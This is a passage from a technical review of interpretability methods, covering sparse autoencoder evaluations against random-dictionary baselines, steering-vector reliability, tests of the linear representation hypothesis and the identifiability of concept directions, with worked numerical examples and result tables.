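In a more realistic version, the most common feature was about 20,000 times as common as the rarest. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. Because most features rarely occur, an SAE can miss most of them and still reconstruct activations reasonably well. An SAE with good reconstruction may therefore be of little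 use for finding a rare concept.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that features would be even harder to recover from real activations, because real features are correlated and theirs were independent. But their artificial data may be harder in another respect, because the active features interfere more with each other. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, so the 19 other active features disturb the value along any one feature's direction by about 0.1 × √19, or 0.44, compared with the feature's own contribution of about 1. With 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation gives 0.26. The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the features, but it can't show what share of a real model's features an SAE finds.

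### Dictionaries that start random and stay there

Korznikov and colleagues used real activations to compare normal SAEs with three restricted versions. Most of their results come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2,304 coordinates per layer.

- **Frozen decoder.** The dictionary's directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder, which decides when each latent is active.
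- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine which inputs activate a latent are random and never change. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, normal SAEs should easily beat these baseline versions. Korznikov and colleagues used three tests besides reconstruction.

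The first is automatic labelling. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each latent from up to 15 texts that strongly activated it, then used the label to distinguish 50 activating texts from 50 random ones.

In sparse probing, the researcher picks the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment. The researcher then tests how well that latent predicts whether a text has the concept. Guessing would be right half the time.

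The editing test, RAVEL, measures how well an edit changes one fact without changing others. The researcher trains a filter to select latents, then replaces their activations on the word "Paris" with their activations on "Tokyo". If the edit works, the model's output should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the chosen fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

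The closest restricted versions scored 0.88 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures combine the best results of different versions. The full results for BatchTopK, averaged over three training runs, are less even.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
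| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

One version matches a normal SAE at editing, but none does at probing, and the version that comes closest at probing is much worse at editing. The frozen decoder also leaves 43% of the variance unexplained, almost three times as much as the normal SAE. With JumpReLU, another common type of SAE, explained variance was 0.58 for the frozen decoder and 0.85 for the normal SAE. Korznikov and colleagues sampled the random directions to match how the model's activations vary. With directions drawn uniformly instead, explained variance fell to 0.43.

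Their own significance tests also favour the normal SAEs. They ran 30 comparisons for each measure, covering two types of SAE, five restricted versions and three layers from two models. The normal SAE did significantly better in all 30 for reconstruction, 21 for probing and 20 for editing.

### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

The best label and editing scores came from the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions are much less random than the name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be

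0.8 × (starting direction) + 0.6 × (any perpendicular direction),

since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature in the layer, wherever it started. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only 1/√2,304, or 0.02, with a given feature.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these directions have almost no chance of lining up with a given feature. However, their calculation covers only exact matches, which require the feature to lie within a cosine of 0.8 of some starting direction. A soft-frozen direction can always reach a partial match, with a cosine of 0.6.

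They also tried tighter limits, and small movements seem to matter. With a limit of 0.95, a direction can still reach a cosine of about 0.31 with any feature. Under this limit, explained variance was 0.69 and the editing score was 0.68, compared with 0.43 and 0.56 for directions drawn in the same way but frozen. The probing score did not improve. It was 0.64 with the tighter limit and 0.67 with frozen directions.

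Another weakness of the label test as a comparison is that a label describes which texts activate a latent, and the encoder determines that. Both versions with a restricted decoder still had a trainable encoder, so their latents could learn to respond to related texts even though their directions stayed near random ones. Activation patterns are random only in the version with a frozen encoder, where about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. That is a substantial share for random patterns, but far below the share for the fully trained version.

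Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs in general, and the results support that narrower conclusion. Neither a good label nor a successful edit is enough to show that the model uses a latent's direction. However, the results don't show that training the directions achieves nothing.

### Choosing the best of 73,728

A large dictionary also gives a researcher many chances to find a good match. The closest of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.09 with a given feature. This is more than four times the typical 0.02, but it still leaves the two directions 85 degrees apart. A researcher who only searches through random directions will therefore almost never find one that coincides with a feature.

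A researcher can find a direction that predicts a concept even if it differs from the concept's own direction. Suppose that activations vary equally in all directions, and that the concept shifts them by 11 standard deviations along its own direction. If the researcher classifies texts by their value along another direction, with the cut-off halfway between the averages for texts with and without the concept, the probability of being right is Φ(11c/2). Here c is the cosine between the two directions, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

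| Direction | Cosine | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Typical random direction | 0.02 | 54% |
| Best of 73,728 random directions | 0.09 | 69% |
| Partly aligned direction | 0.6 | over 99% |

The shift of 11 is arbitrary, and real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. But the example shows how picking the best of many almost useless directions can give accuracy like that reported for probing by Korznikov and colleagues. They also note that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. The editing test involves selection too, because the researcher trains the filter that decides which latents to swap.

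A fair comparison uses a random dictionary with as many directions as the learned one, and tests the direction chosen from each on examples that weren't used to choose it. Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries of equal size, so the small gap in their probing results is more informative than a comparison with one random direction would be.

### How precise the tests are

When two SAEs have similar scores, they may be equally good, or the test may be too noisy or insensitive to tell them apart. Chanin examined this for SAEBench, the source of most of the tests Korznikov and colleagues used. He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, also for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be unlikely to be noise.

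| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels | 0.84 | 0.016 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.035 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.012 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.71 | 0.004 |

By this standard, the 0.03 difference between the normal SAE and the frozen decoder in one-latent probing is too small to interpret from single runs. The 0.05 difference with five latents is well above the threshold. These thresholds account only for randomness in the test itself, and scores also vary between SAEs trained from different starts. Still, the two SAEs score closest in one-latent probing, which is the less precise version of the test.

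In the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues examined, the editing test seems to have been insensitive. All the SAEs, normal and restricted, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that did nothing should score about 0.5, the average of about 0 for changing the chosen fact and 1 for preserving the others. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence about the directions, because the edits may all have failed.

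Chanin also checked whether the tests reflect how well SAEs recover true features, using artificial activations with 16,384 known features. Across 35 trained SAEs and a few controls, those whose directions matched the true features more closely tended to do better at sparse probing, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for features and combinations that the SAEs could be expected to learn. But probing with 16 latents was more than 99% accurate on single features for almost every trained SAE, even though the average cosine between their latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This accuracy therefore barely distinguished SAEs that matched the features well from those that matched them less well.

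Two other tests in the collection did worse. Spurious Correlation Removal, which measures whether removing latents also removes a bias from a classifier, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted Probe Perturbation, which measures whether removing latents damages one classifier but not related ones, had almost no correlation with the truth at its usual setting. When more latents were removed, scores on both tests fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using either test.

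He could not check automatic labels or the editing test in this way, because artificial features have no meaning that can be put into words. The soft-frozen decoder came closest to a normal SAE on those two tests, so it remains unclear how much evidence a good score on either provides that a latent matches a real feature.

### Labels that fail on new tokens

Labels can also be tested on tokens that weren't used to write them. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. They had a language model write a rule for which tokens activate a latent, then tested the rule on held-out tokens. A rule passed if the average of its accuracy on activating tokens and its accuracy on non-activating tokens was at least 75%. The language model found a rule for 79% of randomly chosen latents, but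 only 26% passed.

This result shows how easily a labeller can find a pattern in a list of examples, even if the pattern doesn't hold beyond the list. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a rule usually describes only the core of what activates a latent. The result is not a random baseline, because these latents came from a trained model.

They also started from simple human concepts, such as "starts with the letter b", and looked for matching latents. For each letter in each of 36 SAEs, they considered the latents that covered at least 70% of the letter's tokens and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. Only 5% of the chosen latents matched their letter closely. In the most common case, the latent covered nearly all the letter's tokens but was active on 2.7 times as many tokens in total, so only about a third of the tokens it was active on started with the letter. One latent for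 "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". It seems to represent something like "b near the start", a concept with no English word.

A rule for this latent had an F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of 0.93 on a balanced sample of held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Balanced samples inflate the score of a broad rule because they contain relatively few of the tokens it wrongly accepts.

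How polysemantic a latent looks also depends on the SAE's configuration. In a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents, Zhang and colleagues took the main latent for a letter and counted the letters for which it was active on at least half of the tokens. The average was one letter with 160 latents active per token and almost nine with 640. With only 40, it was 0.3, because more specific latents were active on many of the tokens instead.

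Some concepts appear only in combinations of latents. One latent responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs for arranging and sorting. The tokens that activated both were verbs such as "insert", "attach" and "remove", which a simple rule described with an F1 of 0.94. Of 120 pairs of latents that were often active together, 31% had an overlap that a rule could describe well. Labelling latents one at a time would miss these concepts, much as labelling single units misses concepts spread over several units in a layer.

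### Steering with random directions

Researchers also support a latent's label by adding its direction to a model's activations and observing how the model's writing changes. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which looks for latents that give a language model a particular persona, applies the same test to 50 random directions in each of three layers. A direction passed if it had a consistent effect on more than ten of 12 responses in at least two steering conditions. In the three layers, 72%, 60% and 40% of the random directions passed.

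A consistent change in a model's writing is therefore weak evidence that a direction is meaningful, but the kind of change is more informative. Among the directions that passed, 69–85% of the random ones had consistent effects in fewer than four conditions, compared with 21–26% of the SAE latents. None of the random directions produced the effects that the study links to the model's usual assistant persona.

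The 86 random directions that passed are too few to confidently rule out a rare effect. If 3% of such directions could produce the assistant persona, a sample of 86 would contain none about 7% of the time. The SAE latents had also been filtered before the steering test, while the random directions had not. A fair comparison would filter a random dictionary of the same size in the same way, then steer with the directions that remained.

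## Checking whether a concept lies along one direction

Fitting a CAV, labelling an SAE latent and steering a model all rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a concept lies along a direction. Lee and colleagues trace the hypothesis's current popularity to *Toy Models of Superposition*, and count 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. "Linear" can refer to at least three properties, and a concept can have one of them without the others.

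### Separability, constant shifts and additivity

Let h(x) be a layer's activation vector for an input x.

| Property | Formula | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | w·h(x) + b > 0 exactly when x has the concept | Train a probe and measure its accuracy on new inputs |
| Constant shift | h(x′) − h(x) = v for every pair of inputs that differ only in the concept | Measure the cosine between v and the shifts of new pairs |
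| Additivity | h(x) = c + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + …, where each v depends on one concept only | Predict the activations for new combinations of concepts |

Separability is the easiest condition to satisfy. Suppose plain pictures have activations (0, 0), and adding stripes moves the activations to (1, 1) for a daytime picture and (1, −1) for a night picture. The first unit then separates striped from plain pictures perfectly. The average of these two shifts is (1, 0). More pictures would make the average more precise, but no picture's activations move in that direction, and each shift has a cosine of 0.71 with the average.

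Some researchers use a weaker form of constant shift, in which the direction must stay the same but the length can vary, so h(x′) − h(x) = αv with α > 0.

The best-known test of additivity uses vectors for words. If gender and royalty combine by addition, then

h(queen) = h(king) − h(man) + h(woman).

Rearranged, this means that the shift from king to queen equals the shift from man to woman. For two concepts with two values each, additivity and strict constant shifts are therefore the same claim. They differ if the lengths of the shifts can vary, or if some concepts in a larger set shift consistently and others do not. Lee and colleagues report that the GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but fewer than 30% in a larger one, so the result depends heavily on which concepts researchers test.

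### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a layer has two units and places the days of the week at equal distances around a circle.

| Day | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Monday probe (unit 1 − 0.8) | Shift to the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | (−0.38, 0.78) |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.18 | (−0.85, 0.19) |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | −1.02 | (−0.68, −0.54) |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | −1.70 | (0.00, −0.87) |
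| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | −1.70 | (0.68, −0.54) |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | −1.02 | (0.85, 0.19) |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | −0.18 | (0.38, 0.78) |

The Monday probe is positive only for Monday. Rotating its weights to point at another day gives an equally good probe for that day, so all seven probes are perfect. However, no direction puts the days in order, because the values along any direction rise for at most four days in a row and then fall. Unit 1, for example, has the same value for Tuesday and Sunday.

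The seven vectors from each day to the next point in evenly spaced directions around the circle, so they add up to zero. Averaging them to find a "one day later" vector would therefore give zero, even though the layer represents the order of the days perfectly. Moving one day ahead takes a rotation of 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, which adding a fixed vector cannot produce.

Constant shift can still hold for some concepts on the circle. The shift from Monday to Thursday can be the same vector in every sentence, so "Thursday instead of Monday" could pass the test that "one day later" fails. Additivity can also hold, for instance if each activation is the sum of a point on the circle and a vector for the language of the text.

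Trained language models seem to contain such circles. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which found circular representations of weekdays and months in the middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Yao, Li and Liu say in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) that the models' computation here depends on a two-dimensional structure that no single direction can replace. They still count a plane as a linear feature, so on their reading the circles refute only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

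### Which hypothesis a counterexample refutes

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which networks use directions to represent all their features, from a weak version, in which they represent some features this way. The circles are a counterexample to the strong version, and the survey lists others. Several language models represent the numbers in two-digit additions along a spiral, and one kind of recurrent network uses concentric layers to represent a token's position. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear representation for the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a company and its chief executive. The relations with linear representations were those whose words often occur together in text.

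The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a single good example makes it true. It also gives no reason to expect that another concept, or the same concept in another model, will lie along a direction.

A third version claims that when two inputs differ in only one concept, the shift between them lies in a subspace shared by all such pairs, that a probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. A 2024 theory unites the three claims, but Lee and colleagues point out that its proof covers only a model's last layer, while most probing and steering uses earlier layers. Researchers working with those layers therefore have to test each concept themselves.

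### Vectors for 1,036 concepts

The broadest evidence for directions is a large set of vectors described in *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, and described each contrast in a sentence or two. A language model then invented a situation and wrote a story about it for each side of the contrast. Repeating this across five languages, ten genres and two story-writing models produced 1,000 stories for each side of each contrast, or about two million in total, for roughly $500.

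They ran the stories through language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and averaged the activations over each story's tokens, leaving out the first 50. The concept's vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two sides.

They measured separability with the AUROC, the probability that a random story from the concept's side scores higher along the vector than a random story from the opposite side. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

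| Stories per side | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between two independently fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

With eight stories, the vector already separates new stories well, although refitting it with other stories would give a very different direction.

The two sides also use different words, which makes the high AUROC less impressive. "Sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one. A scorer that used only words and two-word phrases reached a median AUROC of 0.986 on the English stories. But vocabulary does not seem to explain everything. Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive words for each of ten concepts and refitted the vectors. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of at least 0.94 with the originals, and the lowest was 0.78. Vectors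 also separated stories in a language left out of the fitting, with a median AUROC of at least 0.997. A list of Spanish and German words could not separate Mandarin stories, though a model that links "sorry" to its translations might.

The matched stories also provide some evidence about constant shifts. Suppose that each pair's shift is the concept vector plus independent variation, whose average squared length is r times that of the vector. The cosine between two averages, each over n different pairs, is then about

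1 / (1 + r/n).

Scherbakov and colleagues report cosines of about 0.989 for 250 pairs and 0.9945 for 500, and both figures give an r of about 2.8. A single pair's shift would then have a cosine of about 1/√3.8, or 0.51, with the concept vector, which is an angle of about 60 degrees, even though the average direction is very precise. The two stories in a pair differ in more than the concept, so this does not rule out a constant shift, but a stable average is not evidence for one.

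### Reading and steering with the vectors

The vectors also pick out relevant passages in ordinary text. For each side of each contrast, Scherbakov and colleagues took the 128 texts that scored highest among 128,000 chat exchanges or web passages, and marked the tokens with the strongest response. Another language model judged that about half of these texts clearly expressed the concept in a marked passage. Every contrast had at least one such text in every model. Like the test with top images, this one covers only the strongest responses, where random directions can also look meaningful.

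To test steering, they added each vector while a model answered 24 neutral prompts on the concept's theme. A judge gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, relevance and fluency. At the best layer and strength, the combined score averaged 1.18 to 1.27 in the three models. At the highest strength, however, 47% of Qwen3-8B's answers became highly repetitive when steered towards the opposite side of the contrast.

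An experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, used random directions as a control. In Qwen3-8B, steering against the safety-related directions that the jailbreaks had shifted lowered a harmfulness score from 0.53 to 0.08, while random directions lowered it to 0.38. In Llama-3.1-8B, the safety-related directions lowered the score from 0.34 to 0.20, and random directions hardly changed it. The choice of directions clearly mattered, but in Qwen random directions still produced about a third as large a drop.

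Vectors for similar concepts can be hard to separate. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth against coldness has a cosine of 0.94 with the one for empathy against indifference, while its median cosine with the other concepts is 0.16. Scherbakov and colleagues split the stories in half and refitted the vectors to check whether such neighbours were the same direction. For every concept, the distance to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated error, so the two vectors differ. However, a step of length 1 along "warmth" is also a step of 0.94 along "empathy", so a researcher who steers with the warmth vector cannot attribute the effect to warmth alone.

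### Does "three" have the same direction in every picture?

In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) measured shifts directly in 46 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a vector. They tested ten changes, including clean to dirty and two to three. For the number change, they used handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and computer-drawn spheres.

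A picture of two fingers has no counterpart that differs only in showing three, so Sonthalia and colleagues paired the "two" and "three" pictures of each kind to minimise the total distance between their activations. They took the average shift between paired activations as the direction for that kind of picture. They then measured the cosine between this direction and the shifts of other pairs, of the same kind or a different one, and compared the result with that for random pairs of pictures.

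| Encoder | Average cosine, same kind | Average cosine, different kind | Comparisons between kinds above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on category labels | 0.45–0.59 | 0.05 at most | 4 of 12 |
| CLIP | 0.51–0.74 | 0.08–0.29 | 12 of 12 |
| SigLIP | 0.65–0.86 | 0.17–0.54 | 12 of 12 |

CLIP and SigLIP learned to match pictures with captions. Captions can use the word "three" for both fingers and spheres, which may be why the directions in these models agree more.

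Across all encoders and concepts, 99% of the same-kind tests were above chance, but only 52% of the tests between kinds were. The change from dog to horse passed almost every test between kinds, while dry to wet passed only 18%. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that the visual cue matters, since a horse has much the same shape in a sketch as in a photograph, but three dots look nothing like the digit 3.

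An above-chance result on the same-kind test shows little more than that the average activations for "two" and "three" differ. If they differ at all, new shifts will tend to have a positive cosine with that difference. The size of the cosine is more informative, although imperfect pairing lowers it.

Dividing the cosine between kinds by the same-kind cosine for the pictures being tested roughly corrects for the pairing. If the remaining variation is unrelated to the other kind's direction, the result estimates the cosine between the two directions. In CLIP, it is about 0.4 for dots and spheres and 0.15 for dots and fingers. In SigLIP, it is about 0.7 for dots and spheres. So even the encoders that pass every test do not have a single direction for "one more than two".

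These results are evidence for a direction for "three raised fingers" and against one for "three" in general. They don't show whether the numbers lie on a line, because the number test covered only the step from two to three.

### Why steering works on some inputs and not others

If shifts differ between inputs, adding the average shift should help on some inputs and do little or have the opposite effect on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis, found roughly this. Braun used 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Each question had one answer that matched a target behaviour and one that did not. For each set, he averaged the difference between Llama 2-7B-Chat's activations for the two answers over 250 questions, then added this average to the model's activations while it answered 500 other questions.

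Where the shifts had a higher average cosine with the steering vector, steering had a larger effect and moved fewer answers in the wrong direction. In the six sets that steered worst, some shifts were perpendicular to the vector. Steering also worked better where the two groups of activations overlapped less along the vector. Braun measured this with

d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2),

where m₁ and m₂ are the groups' means and s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations. If the values are normally distributed with equal spread, a cut-off halfway between the means is right 69% of the time when d′ is 1 and 98% when it is 4.

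Braun concludes that steering fails when the model represents a behaviour non-linearly, but his measurements also fit a simpler explanation, in which the behaviour has a constant but weak direction that other differences between the answers obscure. This would explain why the sets that steered badly tended to have smaller shifts. Grouping the questions by topic or wording would help distinguish the two explanations. A non-linear representation could give each group its own direction, as in the day and night pictures, whereas unrelated variation would leave the groups with the same average shift.

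Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction either. Braun wrote the training prompts in seven ways, and the resulting steering vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

### Curved concepts without a test for curvature

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) looks for concepts as groups of tokens that may form curved surfaces, or manifolds, rather than assuming that concepts are directions. The method compresses a layer's activations to 50 dimensions while trying to keep neighbouring tokens together, then finds dense groups. In the nine models tested, a median of 45% of tokens belonged to a group.

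Specht and colleagues use the groups to compare layers and models. Two sizes of Qwen model had similar groups, while models from different families had much less in common. These results can show that grouping is useful for comparing models, but they are not evidence that the concepts are curved, because the same method would also find compact, round groups. A linear probe could separate many of those from everything else. Testing for curvature would require fitting both a straight line and a curve to the same activations and comparing their errors on new inputs.

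### Results that depend on the choice of coordinates

Most of this evidence consists of cosines, which can change even when the network's behaviour does not. For example, if you multiply a unit's output by 10 and divide the next layer's weights on that unit by 10, the cosines can change but the network's output stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shift v | (1, 1) | (1, 10) |
| Probe weights w | (1, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
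| Probe's response to the shift, w·v | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine between w and v | 1 | 0.20 |

This is why Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation must state which transformations count as only changing the description. Any invertible linear transformation preserves separability, constant shifts, additivity and the finding that no direction puts the weekdays in order. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosines, and scaling changes lengths. The cosines of 0.94 between warmth and empathy and 0.15 between dots and fingers therefore depend on the choice of coordinates.

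Sometimes the architecture determines which transformations to allow. A transformer's attention layers multiply "query" vectors by "key" vectors. In standard attention, a matching change to the keys can cancel any invertible change to the queries, so the cosine between two query directions can change without changing what the model computes.

Yao and colleagues also ask researchers to state what kind of object they found, how they found it and what they conclude about it. A shift and a probe's weights are both lists of numbers, but the table shows that they change in different ways. This is another reason not to steer with a probe's weights just because the probe works.

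*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) gives a small example of a concept that stays separable while its direction changes. It compares Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, using 200 reasoning questions and 200 factual ones. A single direction separated the two kinds of question perfectly in each version, but the average cosine between the two versions' directions was only about 0.45. Although that is far above chance in 1,024 dimensions, a monitor that kept using the old direction would be about 63 degrees off. The comparison assumes that the two versions share coordinates. The questions were also easy to separate, since a classifier that used only their words had an AUROC of 0.99.

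### What to report in place of one vector

The constant-shift test can fail in several ways, and each calls for a different description.

| What the shifts of new pairs do | What to report |
|---|---|
| Agree within each kind of input but not between kinds | One vector for each kind, and the cosines between them |
| Point in many directions within a small subspace | The subspace, the position of each value in it, and the operation that moves between values |
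| Follow no pattern, although a probe works | The probe's accuracy on new inputs, with no claim about a direction |

For the days of the week, the report would consist of a plane, an angle for each day, and a rotation of 51.4 degrees from each day to the next. To change Monday to Tuesday in the model's representation of a sentence, a researcher would rotate the part of the activations that lies in the plane and leave the rest unchanged.

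A subspace needs a stricter check than a single direction because each extra dimension makes the pairs easier to fit. The researcher should choose the subspace using some of the pairs, then measure what fraction of the squared length of the other pairs' shifts lies inside it. A random subspace with k dimensions in a layer of d units contains k/d of that squared length on average, or 0.2% for a plane in a layer of 1,000 units. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, so a subspace fitted in the same way to shuffled labels is a fairer comparison than a random one.

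Even when one vector seems good enough, a study should report the spread of the cosines as well as their average, and the share of inputs on which steering had the opposite effect. An average cosine of 0.5 could mean that every input shifts at 60 degrees to the vector, or that half of them shift exactly along it and the rest at right angles to it, in which case the vector describes only the first half.

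## Conditions for trusting a concept-based explanation

Cosines and accuracies measure how a direction behaves, but someone who relies on the label "striped" also needs to know what would make the label correct. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives a definition that applies to units and to values along fitted directions.

### What a correct label claims

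They assume that a picture results from several factors, such as stripes and brightness, and that a person understands some of them. A set of machine variables M is aligned with the factors the person understands if each factor has at least one variable, and each variable has the form

M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j).

Here G_π(j) is the one factor that goes with variable j, N_j is independent noise, and the function μ_j meets two requirements.

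1. While G_π(j) stays fixed, M_j does not change, even if someone forces the other factors to change.
2. As G_π(j) increases, the average of M_j always rises or always falls.

Marconato and colleagues compare this to giving a person one knob for each factor and a display of the machine's variables. If turning the "stripes" knob moves one reading steadily, and no other knob moves it, the person can safely call that reading "stripes". Only unit P passes in this example:

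| Stripes | Brightness | Unit P | Unit Q | Unit R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Dark | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | Bright | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Faint | Dark | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Faint | Bright | 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Bold | Dark | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bold | Bright | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Unit R fails the first requirement because its value changes with brightness. Unit Q depends only on stripes but fails the second, since it has the same value for bold stripes as for none. Marconato and colleagues prove that the first requirement is equivalent to disentanglement, so a disentangled unit like Q can still mislead anyone who takes its value as a measure of how striped an image is.

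The definition uses the word "force" because it depends on what would happen if stripes changed and brightness did not, even in a collection where the two always occur together. Training on labels does not guarantee an aligned representation either. Marconato and colleagues describe models trained with labels for the shape and size of a small figure, but not for its position. A classifier can sometimes use the resulting "shape" and "size" values to predict better than chance which corner the figure is nearer to, so the values leak information about position, which cannot happen in an aligned representation.

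The definition allows several units to represent the same concept. Whether a unit meets it depends on the person, since a doctor and a patient do not share the same vocabulary. The definition doesn't require the network to use the variable, so that needs a separate test.

### Why the data cannot settle it

Suppose that size, z₁, and brightness, z₂, vary independently across a set of pictures, each with a standard normal distribution. Now define two mixtures:

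u = 0.71(z₁ + z₂) and v = 0.71(z₁ − z₂).

Each mixture has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and their covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so u and v are also independent standard normal variables. Either size and brightness or u and v can describe every picture, and both descriptions predict the same pictures with the same frequencies. An algorithm that learns only from the pictures has no evidence favouring one description over the other.

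Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this also holds for other distributions. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible transformations mix every factor into every new variable but leave the overall distribution unchanged. For example, one can stretch each factor's scale until its distribution is normal, rotate as above, and then undo the stretching.

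A classifier's accuracy does not show whether its individual units match the factors underlying the data, because rotating a layer's activations and undoing the rotation in the next layer leaves every output the same. Recovering those factors therefore requires assumptions about both the data and the learning method. Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that makes such assumptions reasonable, so their theorem on unsupervised disentanglement does not rule out success in practice.

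"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" (Locatello et al., 2019) reports results from more than 12,000 models, trained with six methods on seven image datasets with known factors. The random seed and the settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did. The study found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels, even when it reused settings that had worked on other datasets.

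### When concepts can be recovered

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, looked for assumptions that are strong enough. Let z be the list of true concept values and e = Dz the layer's activations, where D is an unknown invertible matrix. A method succeeds if it finds a matrix M such that

Me = PSz,

where S rescales the concepts and P reorders them. Each recovered direction then follows exactly one concept. Leemann and colleagues show that any of four sets of conditions is enough.

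| Method | Condition on the concepts | Condition on the layer |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Perpendicular directions |
| ICA | Independent, with at most one normally distributed | Any invertible encoding |
| Disjoint mechanisms | A small change in each concept affects different pixels | Any invertible encoding that ignores changes unrelated to the concepts |
| Independent mechanisms | The concepts' effects on the pixels are perpendicular, and their relative sizes differ between pictures | The same |

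The size and brightness example shows why ICA needs non-normal distributions. The last two methods allow concepts to be correlated, as real concepts often are. The extra condition on relative sizes excludes cases such as dividing a sky into "left" and "right" when "upper" and "lower" would work equally well.

All four results assume as many concepts as units. In superposition there are more, so D cannot be invertible.

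Leemann and colleagues tested the methods on a small classifier with six units, trained on pictures of simple shapes that varied in six attributes. The score below is 1 if each direction predicts exactly one attribute and each attribute has one direction.

| Directions | No correlated attributes | Floor and background colour correlated |
|---|---|---|
| The network's units | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| PCA | 0.34 | 0.37 |
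| ICA | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Disjoint mechanisms | 0.37 | 0.39 |

The units scored worst in both cases. ICA did well only when its assumption held, and a single correlation more than halved its score. The classes depended on only four of the six attributes, so the network could classify without keeping the other two, which probably lowered all the scores. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real images rarely meet their conditions strictly.

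Later work has extended the theory to noisy relationships between concepts and activations. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a small example in which two models of the same activations disagree about what an activation means. With stripes as the concept, it looks like this:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pictures with stripes | 1/2 | 1/4 |
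| Unit is on for striped pictures | Always | Always |
| Unit is on for plain pictures | Never | One time in three |
| Unit is on overall | 1/2 | 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2 |
| Chance of stripes when the unit is on | 100% | 50% |

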